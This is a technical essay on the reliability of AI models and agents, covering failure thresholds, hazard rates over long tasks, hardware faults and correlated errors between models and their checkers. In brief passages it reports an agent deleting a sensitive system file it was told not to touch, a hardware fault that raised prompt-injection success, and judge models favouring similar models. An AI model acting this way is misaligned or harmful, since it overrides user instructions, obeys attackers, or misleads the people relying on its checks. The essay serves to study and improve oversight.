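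This dispute began with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), an Apple study that tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. As the puzzles grew, accuracy declined gradually, then collapsed to near zero past a threshold that differed between models. Near that threshold, the models also began to reason less, although they had plenty of output budget left. Writing the solution procedure into the prompt did not move the threshold.

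Critics soon found faults in the tests. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be left with whom. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs when the boat holds three, yet the Apple team counted failures on such cases. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that models cut their answers short when the list of moves was very long, even though they could write a compact program to generate it. An earlier version of the comment attributed this to hard limits on output length, but the revised version acknowledges that most models stopped well before reaching those limits.

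The objections explain only part of the collapse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 moves, although it solved Tower of Hanoi nearly perfectly at 31 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, and therefore in the training data. If they are right, a model can reach a failure threshold wherever familiar examples run out, and a general formula for difficulty won't predict where that is.

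Srivastava and colleagues avoided both faults. They used solver programs to confirm that every problem had an answer, and they excluded problems whose shortest answer would exceed the model's output limit. Sharp drops still appeared. But removing tools lowered overall accuracy by about 17% for GPT-5 and 44% for the much smaller GPT-5-nano. A designer who finds a threshold on a long, exact procedure should therefore test whether it disappears when the model can write and run code. Newer models have probably moved many of these thresholds, so the published ones are a poor guide to any current system.

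### Longer tasks

To use METR's 50% time horizon, a designer has to know how an agent's success rate changes for tasks shorter or longer than the horizon. Toby Ord's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (Forethought, 2025) proposes a simple model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person, like a machine part on the flat stretch of the bathtub curve.

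If an agent fails at a constant rate, its time horizon is a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The rate would be constant if long tasks were chains of subtasks that must all succeed, and if agents rarely repaired their earlier mistakes. A constant rate implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of about a quarter.

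In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last:

success = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

Here t is the length of the task, T is the 50% horizon, and k sets how the hazard rate changes. The hazard is constant when k is 1, rises when k is above 1, as in a part that wears out, and falls when k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6. They changed little as models improved, so better models had longer horizons, but their success rates declined with task length in much the same way. For people, k was about 0.37.

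The table applies the formula to a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

| | k = 1 (constant hazard) | k = 0.6 (agents) | k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 1-hour task | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Success on a 10-hour task | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Longest task with 80% success | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 28 minutes |
| Longest task with 99% success | 9 minutes | 30 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

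At the 99% horizon, success is 0.99, so (t/T)^k equals −log₂ 0.99, or about 0.0145. At k = 1, t is 0.0145 × 10 hours, or about 9 minutes. At k = 0.6, t is 0.0145^(1/0.6) × 10 hours, or about 30 seconds. A lower k improves the odds on very long tasks but worsens them on short ones, which is bad for anyone who needs high reliability.

The bottom row can't be taken literally, because skilled people do many things lasting longer than 0.4 seconds with 99% reliability. METR uses a different curve, the log-logistic, which Hamilton found fitted slightly better. The two curves nearly agree in the middle, but the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic's, or 30 seconds rather than about 10 minutes in the example. Ord finds the Weibull slightly more plausible before looking at the data, but he stresses that the data can't settle which curve is right and calls 99% horizons deeply uncertain.

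Estimates for single models are noisier still. Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. An unusually low k would explain the gap, but its fitted k was close to other agents', which puzzled Ord. Even the 50% figures depend on the method. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Modelling choices matter more as models solve most of METR's tasks, because few tasks are then hard enough to help estimate the curve precisely. A designer who needs 99% success should measure it on short tasks rather than extrapolate from a published 50% horizon.

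METR's tasks are also a mixture, and performance drops more sharply when researchers lengthen one kind of task at a time. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this for web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robots in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*. They defined a task's length as the fewest actions needed to complete it. Finding and buying wireless headphones under $200 has a length of 8, even if an agent takes more actions. They lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or by joining separate tasks into one.

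The success rates of GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet were fairly stable for small task extensions, then dropped sharply to near zero. Performance on web tasks collapsed after very few extensions, while performance on operating-system and database tasks held up longer. Even a small extension made performance on robot tasks much worse. Wang and colleagues treat the breaking point as a region on the curve instead of a single number, and they find no universal breaking point.

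Poor planning and lost instructions accounted for many of the failures. In one example, a user told an agent not to modify sensitive system files. The agent later wrote and ran a script that deleted one, even though the instruction was still in the text it was processing. A run like this can look normal for a long time before a single step does serious damage.

The time a task takes a person can also be a misleading measure of its length. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks in three kinds of work, three times each, and gave partial credit for completed subtasks. As tasks got longer by this measure, average scores fell by half for software but hardly at all for documents.

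| Time a person would need | Software | Web research | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 2 hours or more | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Models read faster than people, so a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as opening a file), while a software task that takes a person just as long may need 15 to 25.

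Models differed widely in how much their success rates fell as tasks got longer. The mean across all ten fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 60%, 51% and 52% on the longer ones. Mistral Nemo, a small model, fell from 54% on the shortest tasks to 12% in the next band, while DeepSeek V3 stayed at 93% in both and still succeeded on 80% of the longest tasks.

Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than a constant error rate would predict, but their conclusion depends on the task lengths they assume. For Mistral Nemo, they assume that tasks in the second band are twice as long as those in the first and predict 29% success, well above the observed 12%. The bands also allow those tasks to be six times as long, in which case a constant rate would predict only about 2%. The model would then have done better than a constant rate predicts, which is consistent with Hamilton's falling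 hazard.

### What happens within a run

The time-horizon data show how success differs between short and long tasks, but not when in a run the agent went wrong. A falling hazard in these data is therefore not evidence that an agent becomes safer as it works, or that one which has survived the first five hours is unlikely to fail in the sixth.

Some long tasks go wrong almost immediately. For GLM-4.5 Air, one of the stronger models in Khanal and colleagues' study, the share of runs that ended before completing the first subtask rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. Small errors that build up slowly can't explain failures that early, so the longest tasks must have been harder from the beginning.

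Other runs begin sensibly and then turn incoherent. Khanal and colleagues look for such "meltdowns" in the mix of tools an agent uses. For each stretch of five tool calls, they calculate the entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of calls to tool i. The entropy ranges from 0 when all five calls go to the same tool to 2.32 bits when each goes to a different one. A meltdown begins when the entropy is rising and passes 1.71 bits, which takes at least four different tools in five calls.

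On the longest tasks, 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs met this definition, typically around step 17, as did 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, typically around step 24. For each of the other eight models, the figure was 4% or less. Yet DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 had the highest scores on those tasks. Khanal and colleagues suggest that stronger models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes spiral out of control.

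The measure may be part of the explanation. An agent may be doing good work when it uses four tools in quick succession to read a file, search the web, write a change and run a test. If an agent is stuck on one repeated call, its entropy is zero, so it goes undetected. (A separate check stopped runs that repeated an identical call too often.) The 19% is therefore better evidence of how varied the runs were than of how many broke down. The later section on monitoring discusses whether any such signal can catch a failing run in time.

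Checking every step shows more directly whether failure is sudden or gradual. *How Fast Do Agents Rot* (Mittal, 2026) does this with artificial tasks, such as tracking account balances through a series of transactions. It tested nine models, mostly small or old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. In long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third. A constant error rate fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, and a threshold fitted better in the other eight.

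One of Mittal's tasks shows how abrupt a threshold can be. The agent had to follow a hidden chain of links, inspecting each one to discover the next. Seven of the nine models always reached a target two links away, but none reached a target 16 links away more than a third of the time. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded on every run at two and four links and on 87% of runs at eight. If its error rate per link had stayed constant, it would have succeeded on 76% of runs (0.87²) at 16 links, but it succeeded on 13%. The published rates are consistent with about 15 runs at each length, which is a small sample, but chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large.

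The falling accuracy doesn't establish that the hazard, the chance of a first error at each step, rises during a run, although Mittal reads it that way and may be right. The figures include steps taken after an agent has already gone wrong. Because the models rarely recovered from an error, accuracy would fall during a run even if the hazard stayed constant. With a constant 3% hazard and no recovery, 86% of runs would still be correct after 5 steps, 63% after 15 and 47% after 25. To measure the hazard, a tester has to calculate the error rate at each step using only the runs that were correct up to that point.

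The hazard can fall across a set of tasks even if it rises within every run. Suppose an agent starts 1,000 runs, half on easy tasks and half on hard ones. On easy tasks, the chance of failing is 1% in the first hour, 2% in the second, and so on. On hard tasks, it is 50%, then 60%, 70% and 80%.

| Hour | Easy runs still going at the start | Hard runs still going at the start | Hazard, easy | Hazard, hard | Hazard, all runs together |
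|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 1% | 50% | 25.5% |
| 2 | 495 | 250 | 2% | 60% | 21.5% |
| 3 | 485 | 100 | 3% | 70% | 14.5% |
| 4 | 471 | 30 | 4% | 80% | 8.6% |

The risk rises every hour on both kinds of task, but the overall hazard falls by two-thirds because the hard runs fail early and leave mostly easy ones. Ord had noted a similar effect in the data on people. Pooling people of different ability makes success decline more slowly than it would under a constant hazard, even if each person's own hazard is constant. METR found that an agent always succeeded on about a third of tasks near its horizon and always failed on another third, which suggests this kind of mixture. A k of 0.6 is therefore no reason to relax supervision late in a run.

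Two common attempts to help agents through long runs did not work in these studies. Mittal shortened the history that the model had to process, and the decline became steeper. Each doubling of the number of steps normally cut the odds of success by about 36%, but by about 50% with the shortened history. Giving the model all the instructions at once did not slow the decline either, and success was lower from the start. Mittal concludes that the number of dependent steps causes the decline, not the length of the text. Khanal and colleagues gave agents a notepad for important observations, which lowered scores on long tasks for six of the ten models and made no real difference for the other four. Better memory designs may work, but a designer should test them before relying on them.

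### Faults in the hardware

A model's weights are stored in physical memory, where radiation, unstable voltage and ageing can flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. Modern memory can correct single flipped bits, but several flips at once may go uncorrected. These faults are random, like the breakdown of a machine part, but their effects range from none to a fluent wrong answer.

*Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports tests that flipped bits at different rates in small models of 1 billion to 8 billion weights. It cites typical rates of 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ per bit for protected data-centre memory, and up to about 10⁻⁷ for chips that run at reduced voltage to save energy. A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each has 128 billion bits. At 10⁻¹² it would most likely have no flipped bits, at 10⁻⁹ about 128, and at 10⁻⁷ nearly 13,000.

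In mathematics, the corrupted answers got worse in stages. At low rates, most were fluent but illogical. At higher rates, the models also mixed languages or stopped early, and finally they produced strings of meaningless tokens. In programming, the change was more sudden. Up to a rate of 10⁻⁹, most corrupted answers were fluent but illogical, and above it they were all meaningless tokens. The models tolerated far more flips in the part that turns input tokens into numbers than in the layers that do most of the computation.

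Mild damage is harder for a safeguard to detect than severe damage. A simple filter can catch meaningless tokens, but faulty reasoning in good English gives no obvious sign that the model has failed.

An agent can sometimes recover from a fault when a model giving a single answer could not. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight, left the damage in place for the whole run, and compared the results with clean runs. Two of the three models tested recovered from about a quarter of malformed tool calls and completed the task, while the third recovered from only 3%. When agents recovered, they noticed that nothing had changed, or compared the call with the tool's specification, and tried again.

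No agent recovered from a "token storm", in which the model repeats one token until it reaches its output limit. Across the tests with one model, Qwen3.6-27B, faults increased output by 38%, and runs with storms produced 96% of that increase. A cap on output length would limit the waste.

Some faults changed what an agent did without breaking its language or its tool calls. Agents misread numbers, altered transactions without reason and sent reports to the wrong place. The researchers also tested prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Random faults barely changed the attack success rate for Qwen3.6-27B, which went from 32.7% to 32.5%. But when the researchers ran the whole test with one fault that had led to a successful attack, the rate rose from 31% to 43%. In the tasks that used the messaging program Slack, it rose from 57% to 92%. The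 fault did not reduce performance on ordinary tasks.

The researchers picked that fault for its effect, so it shows what can happen but not how often it does. Still, it is a clear case of an average hiding a sudden change. An operator who monitored only ordinary task success would have seen nothing wrong with that copy.

Unlike a gap in training, a hardware fault affects only one copy of a model. A damaged weight stays damaged until the operator reloads the model, so retrying on the same machine runs into the same fault, but retrying on another machine avoids it. Operators can also detect a lasting fault, even if it hasn't affected any answers, by comparing a checksum of the weights in memory with that of the original file.

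### Finding the threshold in your own system

A test can start with a quantity that varies in real use, such as the number of invoices in a batch or files in a change, and hold everything else as constant as possible. For work that consists of steps, the quantity can be the fewest actions that would complete it, which is the measure Wang and colleagues use. The number of actions an agent takes is a poor measure, because an agent can waste 50 actions on a short task.

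The next step is to build longer versions of the same tasks. Inserting necessary steps tests whether the agent can keep track of a longer chain, and joining separate tasks tests whether it can handle several goals at once. Before attributing a failure to the model, evaluators need to confirm that every version has a solution and that the answer fits within the output limit. The Apple study shows how easily an impossible test can be mistaken for a threshold at which the model suddenly fails.

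Task length can be doubled at each step, for example from 5 invoices to 10, 20, 40 and 80. With 20 tasks at each length and five runs of each task, that takes 500 runs. If success drops between two lengths, testing several lengths in between can show whether the drop is sudden or gradual. Keeping the easier tasks in later rounds helps detect any change in the system, and scoring them separately prevents them from raising the average for the longer tasks.

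Then compare the results with a constant error rate, which predicts that success at double the length is the square of success at the original length. An agent that succeeds on 95% of 10-invoice batches should succeed on about 90% of 20-invoice batches, 81% at 40 and 66% at 80. If it scores 94%, 92% and then 20%, there is a threshold between 40 and 80. If it does much better than predicted at the longer lengths, the hazard is falling or the tasks are a mixture. The Weibull formula turns the comparison into a number. For success rates S₁ at one length and S₂ at twice that length,

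k = log₂(ln S₂ / ln S₁)

A constant error rate gives k = 1. Qwen2.5-72B's fall from 87% to 13% on the chain of links is much steeper and gives a k of about 3.9. The formula needs some failures at both lengths, and k is very uncertain when failures are few.

The curve is worth drawing for each task, or at least for each kind of task, as well as for the average. If most tasks switch from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing, but at different lengths, the average can look smooth even though there are many separate thresholds. The system needs a limit for each kind of task in that case, because a single limit set from the average would be too strict for some and too loose for others.

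If a program or a person can check the steps of a long agent run, it helps to record the step at which the first error occurs. The hazard at each step is the number of first errors there divided by the number of runs that reached it without an error. Runs that finish successfully are excluded from the calculation for later steps but don't count as failures. The share of runs expected to remain correct through a given step is the product of one minus the hazard at every step up to and including that one. Plotted by step, these shares form a Kaplan–Meier curve.

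Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, applied this method to 84,540 runs of a game based on the marshmallow test. In each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward and end the run or wait for a larger one. About 6% took the small reward at the start and about 18% took it at some point, so the risk of taking it after the start averaged less than 1% per step. A system with that profile would need its check at the start. The game is a simplified test, and the figures pool eight mostly small or older models under many different prompts, so differences among them may explain some of the early failures. To separate these influences, Bogdanov and colleagues fit a regression that gives each step its own baseline risk and adds terms for the model and the test conditions. A tester can use the same kind of regression with terms for kinds of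 task.

Finally, operators should set the operating limit below the region where success falls, at a task length where tests have shown the required reliability. Showing high reliability takes many tests. Even if an agent succeeds on all of 100 different tasks, its true success rate could be as low as 97%, at 95% confidence, and showing 99% takes about 300 successes in a row. A new model version can raise or lower the threshold, so operators should repeat the tests around the limit before switching versions.

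## Measuring whether two checkers fail together

The tests so far concern a single model working alone. Most safeguards add a checker, which can be another model, a program or a person that reviews the work before it takes effect. A checker helps only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the model it checks. Suppose a model decides 1,000 insurance claims and gets 100 wrong, and its checker normally misses 20% of wrong decisions. If the checker does no worse on this model's errors than on errors from other sources, 20 wrong decisions get through, but if it shares all of the model's misunderstandings, all 100 do.

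### Why separate checks fail on the same cases

Two checks can fail together even if neither copied anything from the other. Engineers worked this out in the 1980s for critical software, where separate teams wrote the same program in the hope that their bugs would differ. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, begin with a function θ(x), the share of a population of programmers whose programs would fail on input x. If two programs come from that population independently, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs the programs will meet in use,

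chance that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Independence would give only the first term. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Some inputs nearly always are harder than others, so separately written programs should fail together more often than independence predicts. (Knight and Leveson's experiment with human programmers, which the next section describes, found that they do.)

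Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the same reasoning to a maker and a checker. Let b(x) be the chance that the maker gets case x wrong, and t(x) the chance that the checker misses the error if there is one. An error then escapes on that case with probability b(x) × t(x). Write each chance as its average plus a deviation from the average. When the product is averaged over all cases, the terms with a single deviation cancel out, which leaves

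escape rate = average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is the average product of the two deviations. It is positive when the checker is weakest on the same cases as the maker, and negative when the checker is strongest on those cases.

For example, suppose half of all cases are easy and half are hard. The maker errs on 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones, or 10% overall. Each of the three checkers below misses 20% of errors on average.

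| Checker | Errors missed on easy cases | Errors missed on hard cases | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak on the same cases as the maker | 4% | 36% | 3.28% |
| Equally good on all cases | 20% | 20% | 2.00% |
| Weak on the opposite cases | 36% | 4% | 0.72% |

The worst of these checkers misses more than four times as many errors as the best, although they would all score the same on a test with errors spread evenly over the cases.

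The bottom row matches a result in Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). They extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs written by deliberately different methods, and showed that such differences make simultaneous failure less likely. If the covariance is negative, the pair fails together less often than independent programs would. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* notes that even if the covariance is positive, Eckhardt and Lee's result is the worst case. This is because (b − t)² can't be negative, so a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of the two pairs that each use one method twice. Littlewood reached a similar conclusion in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* for hardware whose chance of failure varies with its surroundings.

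These results show what is possible, but not which methods have opposite weaknesses, so a designer still has to measure that. The formula also assumes that the maker's error and the checker's miss are independent on any given case. That assumption may fail if the checker reads the maker's persuasive explanation before judging, and more errors will then escape than the two difficulty curves predict.

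### The coincident-failure ratio

Nobody can find b(x) and t(x) for every possible case, but a tester can measure their combined effect. Ghanem proposes the coincident-failure ratio:

ρ = escape rate / (maker's error rate × checker's miss rate on planted errors)

Planted errors are ones that someone or something other than the maker has put into the work. If the maker errs on 10% of cases and a checker misses 20% of planted errors, we would expect 2% of cases to end in an undetected error. If the checker misses 60% of the maker's own errors, 6% of cases do, and the ratio of actual to expected is 3. The maker's error rate cancels out, so the ratio is the checker's miss rate on the maker's own errors divided by its miss rate on planted errors, 60% / 20%. A ratio of 1 means the maker and checker fail independently. The three checkers in the table have ratios of 1.64, 1 and 0.36.

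Besides the maker's own errors and the planted ones, Ghanem's test set includes matching pieces of correct work, because a checker that rejects everything never misses an error. Ghanem also recommends calculating a separate ratio for each type of error, since a code checker might fail independently of the maker on memory bugs but miss the same access-control bugs that the maker misses. The ratio has to be measured again whenever either model changes. Ghanem has proposed the ratio but not yet measured it for any pair of models.

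The ratio depends on which cases the tester plants errors in. The checker in the table's top row misses 32.8% of the maker's own errors. If all the planted errors are in easy cases, it misses only 4% of them, and the ratio is 8.2 instead of 1.64. If they are all in hard cases, it misses 36%, and the ratio of 0.91 makes the pair look slightly better than independent. Planted errors therefore need the same mix of easy and hard cases as the real work.

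The comparison errors also need to be about as subtle as the maker's. Any checker will catch an obvious typing mistake more often than a plausible misreading of a contract, so comparing the two would give a high ratio even if the maker and checker had nothing in common. Real errors from unrelated models are usually better than invented ones. It also helps to give both sets of errors to another, unrelated checker. If that checker also misses three times as many of the maker's errors, they are probably hard to spot, and replacing the original checker with a less similar one may gain little.

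The escape rate, the share of all cases in which the maker errs and the checker misses the error, determines whether the system is safe enough. The ratio indicates how much a checker with different weaknesses might help, but not how good the current checker is. If the maker errs in 10% of cases, a checker that misses 1% of planted errors and 4% of the maker's has a ratio of 4 but lets errors through in only 0.4% of cases. A checker that misses half of both has a perfect ratio of 1 but lets errors through in 5% of cases.

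### How large the test set has to be

With 100 of the maker's errors and 100 planted ones, a checker that misses 60 and 20 of them has a measured ratio of 3. The uncertainty depends mainly on the number of misses:

s = √((1 − 0.6)/60 + (1 − 0.2)/20) ≈ 0.22

The 95% interval runs from 3/e^(1.96s) to 3 × e^(1.96s), or about 2.0 to 4.6. This is enough to show that the two checkers fail together, but the interval is too wide to estimate precisely how strongly.

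Weaker dependence takes far more data to detect. If the checker misses 30 of 100 errors of one kind and 20 of 100 of the other, the ratio is 1.5 and the interval runs from 0.9 to 2.5, so the pair could still be independent. With 400 errors of each kind and the same miss rates, the interval narrows to between 1.2 and 1.9. A maker that errs on 10% of cases needs about 4,000 cases with known answers to produce 400 errors, and one that errs on 1% needs about 40,000. Estimating a separate ratio for each type of error multiplies the number of cases needed.

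A tester can also skip the ratio and test the pair as a whole, but showing a low failure rate this way takes many test cases. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 requires about 4,600 consecutive failure-free cases, and a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 requires about 46,000. Engineers completed a test of this kind on the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency. Testing maker and checker separately and multiplying their failure rates would take fewer cases, but it assumes a ratio of 1.

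### How alike the errors of different models are

Published comparisons of language models mostly use multiple-choice tests, where thousands of answers are already available. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On a second set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choices. In both sets, more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even after the researchers accounted for which company had made them.

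Identical wrong answers are the most dangerous kind for a system that compares two models, because different wrong answers would show up as a disagreement. But this measure leaves out how often two models err on the same question. Two models that were both wrong on the same question only once in 1,000 would score 100% if they gave the same wrong answer. A faulty answer key also inflates the score, because two models that both give the correct answer then count as agreeing on an error. The effect is largest for accurate models, because these false errors make up a larger share of their recorded errors.

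Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that corrects for accuracy. They started from an older one, which counts how often two models are both right or both wrong. Two models that are each 90% accurate and err independently will match in this sense on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually match on 94%, their similarity is the excess over chance divided by the largest possible excess:

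(0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.67

The older measure treats two different wrong answers as a match. Goel and colleagues count only identical answers as a match, and they use the probability each model gives every option instead of only its top choice. By this measure, the mistakes of leading models became more alike as the models became more capable.

The measure has two weaknesses. Agreement on right answers raises the score as well as agreement on wrong ones, although only shared wrong answers let errors through a check. Its baseline for chance agreement also treats all questions as equally hard, so part of the measured similarity comes from the shared difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described. This second weakness matters little to a designer, because shared errors on hard cases go uncaught whatever their cause.

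The trend means upgrading both models may help less than expected. Suppose new versions cut the maker's error rate from 10% to 5% and the checker's miss rate on planted errors from 20% to 10%, but the ratio rises from 1.5 to 4. The escape rate then falls only from 3% to 2%. If the ratio had stayed at 1.5, the escape rate would have fallen to 0.75%.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Developers often have several models judge the same piece of work and follow the majority. The correlation between the judges' errors can be converted into an effective number of votes. The average of n independent votes, each with variance s², has a variance of s²/n. If every pair of votes has a correlation of r, the variance grows to s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. That is the variance of a smaller number of independent votes:

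effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as correct. Across the 36 pairs of judges, the average correlation between errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes, with a 95% interval of 2.07 to 2.31. Five judges would have been equivalent to 1.95.

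All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs of sentences. If their errors had been independent, that should have happened less than once. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar sets of sentences, the best single judge beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

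At a correlation of 0.391, the formula levels off at 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes, no matter how many judges are added. This limit applies only if the new judges are as correlated as the old ones, though Kohli concludes that no panel of current models can exceed it. The correlations between pairs in the study ranged from 0.161 to 0.603. Two judges with the lowest correlation are worth 1.72 votes, which is most of what all nine judges were worth together, while two with the highest are worth 1.25.

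The vote count also doesn't account for differences in skill, which is why a panel worth two votes can lose to one good judge. Some of the "errors" may also be defensible. Kohli drew a third of the items from those the annotators disagreed on most, and models that share a reasonable minority reading look correlated. Kohli tested whether difficulty explained the panel's shortfall by sorting the items into three levels of human disagreement, which accounted for only 6.8% of it. But the sentences people disagree on aren't necessarily the ones that are hard for models, so the study can't fully separate shared difficulty from shared training.

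### When models judge their own work

Maker and checker are most closely related when they are the same model, and models tend to favour their own work. Ghanem cites experiments in which models scored their own text higher than human annotators did, and the bias was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own writing.

Using a different model as the judge doesn't fully solve this, because judges also favor models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark other models' written answers to difficult questions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. All nine judges gave models more similar to themselves higher marks than those models' accuracy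 explained.

Shared errors alone can produce this pattern, even if the judge doesn't recognize the other model's style. A judge with no answer key has to rely on its own knowledge, so it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones, sometimes marking their right answers wrong. Hiding which model wrote an answer doesn't correct an error that both models make. A team that uses one model to estimate another's error rate will therefore undercount the errors the two models share. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pairing of model and judge against known answers.

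### Why a different vendor's name proves little

The usual way to avoid these problems is to buy the checker from another company, and software safety standards encourage this. According to Ghanem, the verification standard IEEE 1012 defines independence as technical, managerial and financial separation from the developer. But two companies can meet all three conditions while licensing the same model.

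Ghanem lists six things that a maker and a checker can share: training data, ancestry of the weights, training methods and company practices, tools and prompts, the method of checking, and the standard the work is checked against. Using a different vendor removes the overlap in company practices and part of the overlap in ancestry, but vendors still train on much of the same public text and code. A shared standard is the hardest of the six to test for. If maker and checker both work from a mistaken specification, the work passes every check, and a coincident-failure ratio won't reveal the problem if the tester used the same specification to decide what counts as an error.

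Among the 71 models, Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of all questions, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. Across all pairs in that set, having the same maker raised agreement on errors by only 2.2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by about 5.5. In the larger set, a shared company added 6.6 points and a shared architecture added 7.6. Using different vendors therefore helps somewhat on average, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular pair will make different errors.

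Littlewood and colleagues explain that different ways of working lead to different products, which may or may not fail differently. Only differences in how they fail provide protection. Separating teams can also make mistakes harder to catch. Boeing decided against separately written versions of the flight software for its 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the talks between software and systems engineers that help catch mistakes in the requirements.

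The outputs of two models are a better guide than their vendors, though a weak one. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how unlike two models were by compressing their responses separately and together, since texts with common patterns take up less space when compressed as one. If C is the compressed size, the distance between texts x and y is

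(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

If two texts compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and to 180 bytes together, their distance is 0.67. If they compress to 125 bytes together, it is 0.21. Texts can also look alike because they use the same characters, so the researchers shuffled the bytes of each response, measured the distances again and removed the part of the original distances that the shuffled ones explained.

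They then compared these distances with how much more often than chance the same pairs gave identical wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. Pairs that wrote less alike shared fewer errors on all ten. After controlling for accuracy and similarity in meaning, the average rank correlation between distance and shared errors was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). Excess agreement on errors was 48% lower in the least alike group of pairs than in the most alike group, but still above chance. After controlling for accuracy, similarity in meaning between responses barely predicted shared errors.

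A correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the rankings, and the result depends on the shuffling step. Without it, pairs that looked less alike shared slightly more errors. The study covers only models answering questions, not agents with tools, and doesn't test whether picking unlike models makes a system more reliable. Still, the method is cheap to run and doesn't need an answer key or access to the weights. A designer with twenty candidate checkers could use it to decide which three or four to test first on the maker's errors.

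## Running several copies or several models and comparing their answers

The cheapest way to add redundancy to a large model is to run it again and compare the answers. For more money, a designer can ask several models, have several programs written from one specification, vote on every step of a long task, or give the work to a team of agents. As with a maker and its checker, the gain depends on how often the attempts fail separately.

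### One model, several runs

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly on 90% of runs and its errors are random. A majority of three runs is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 97.2%

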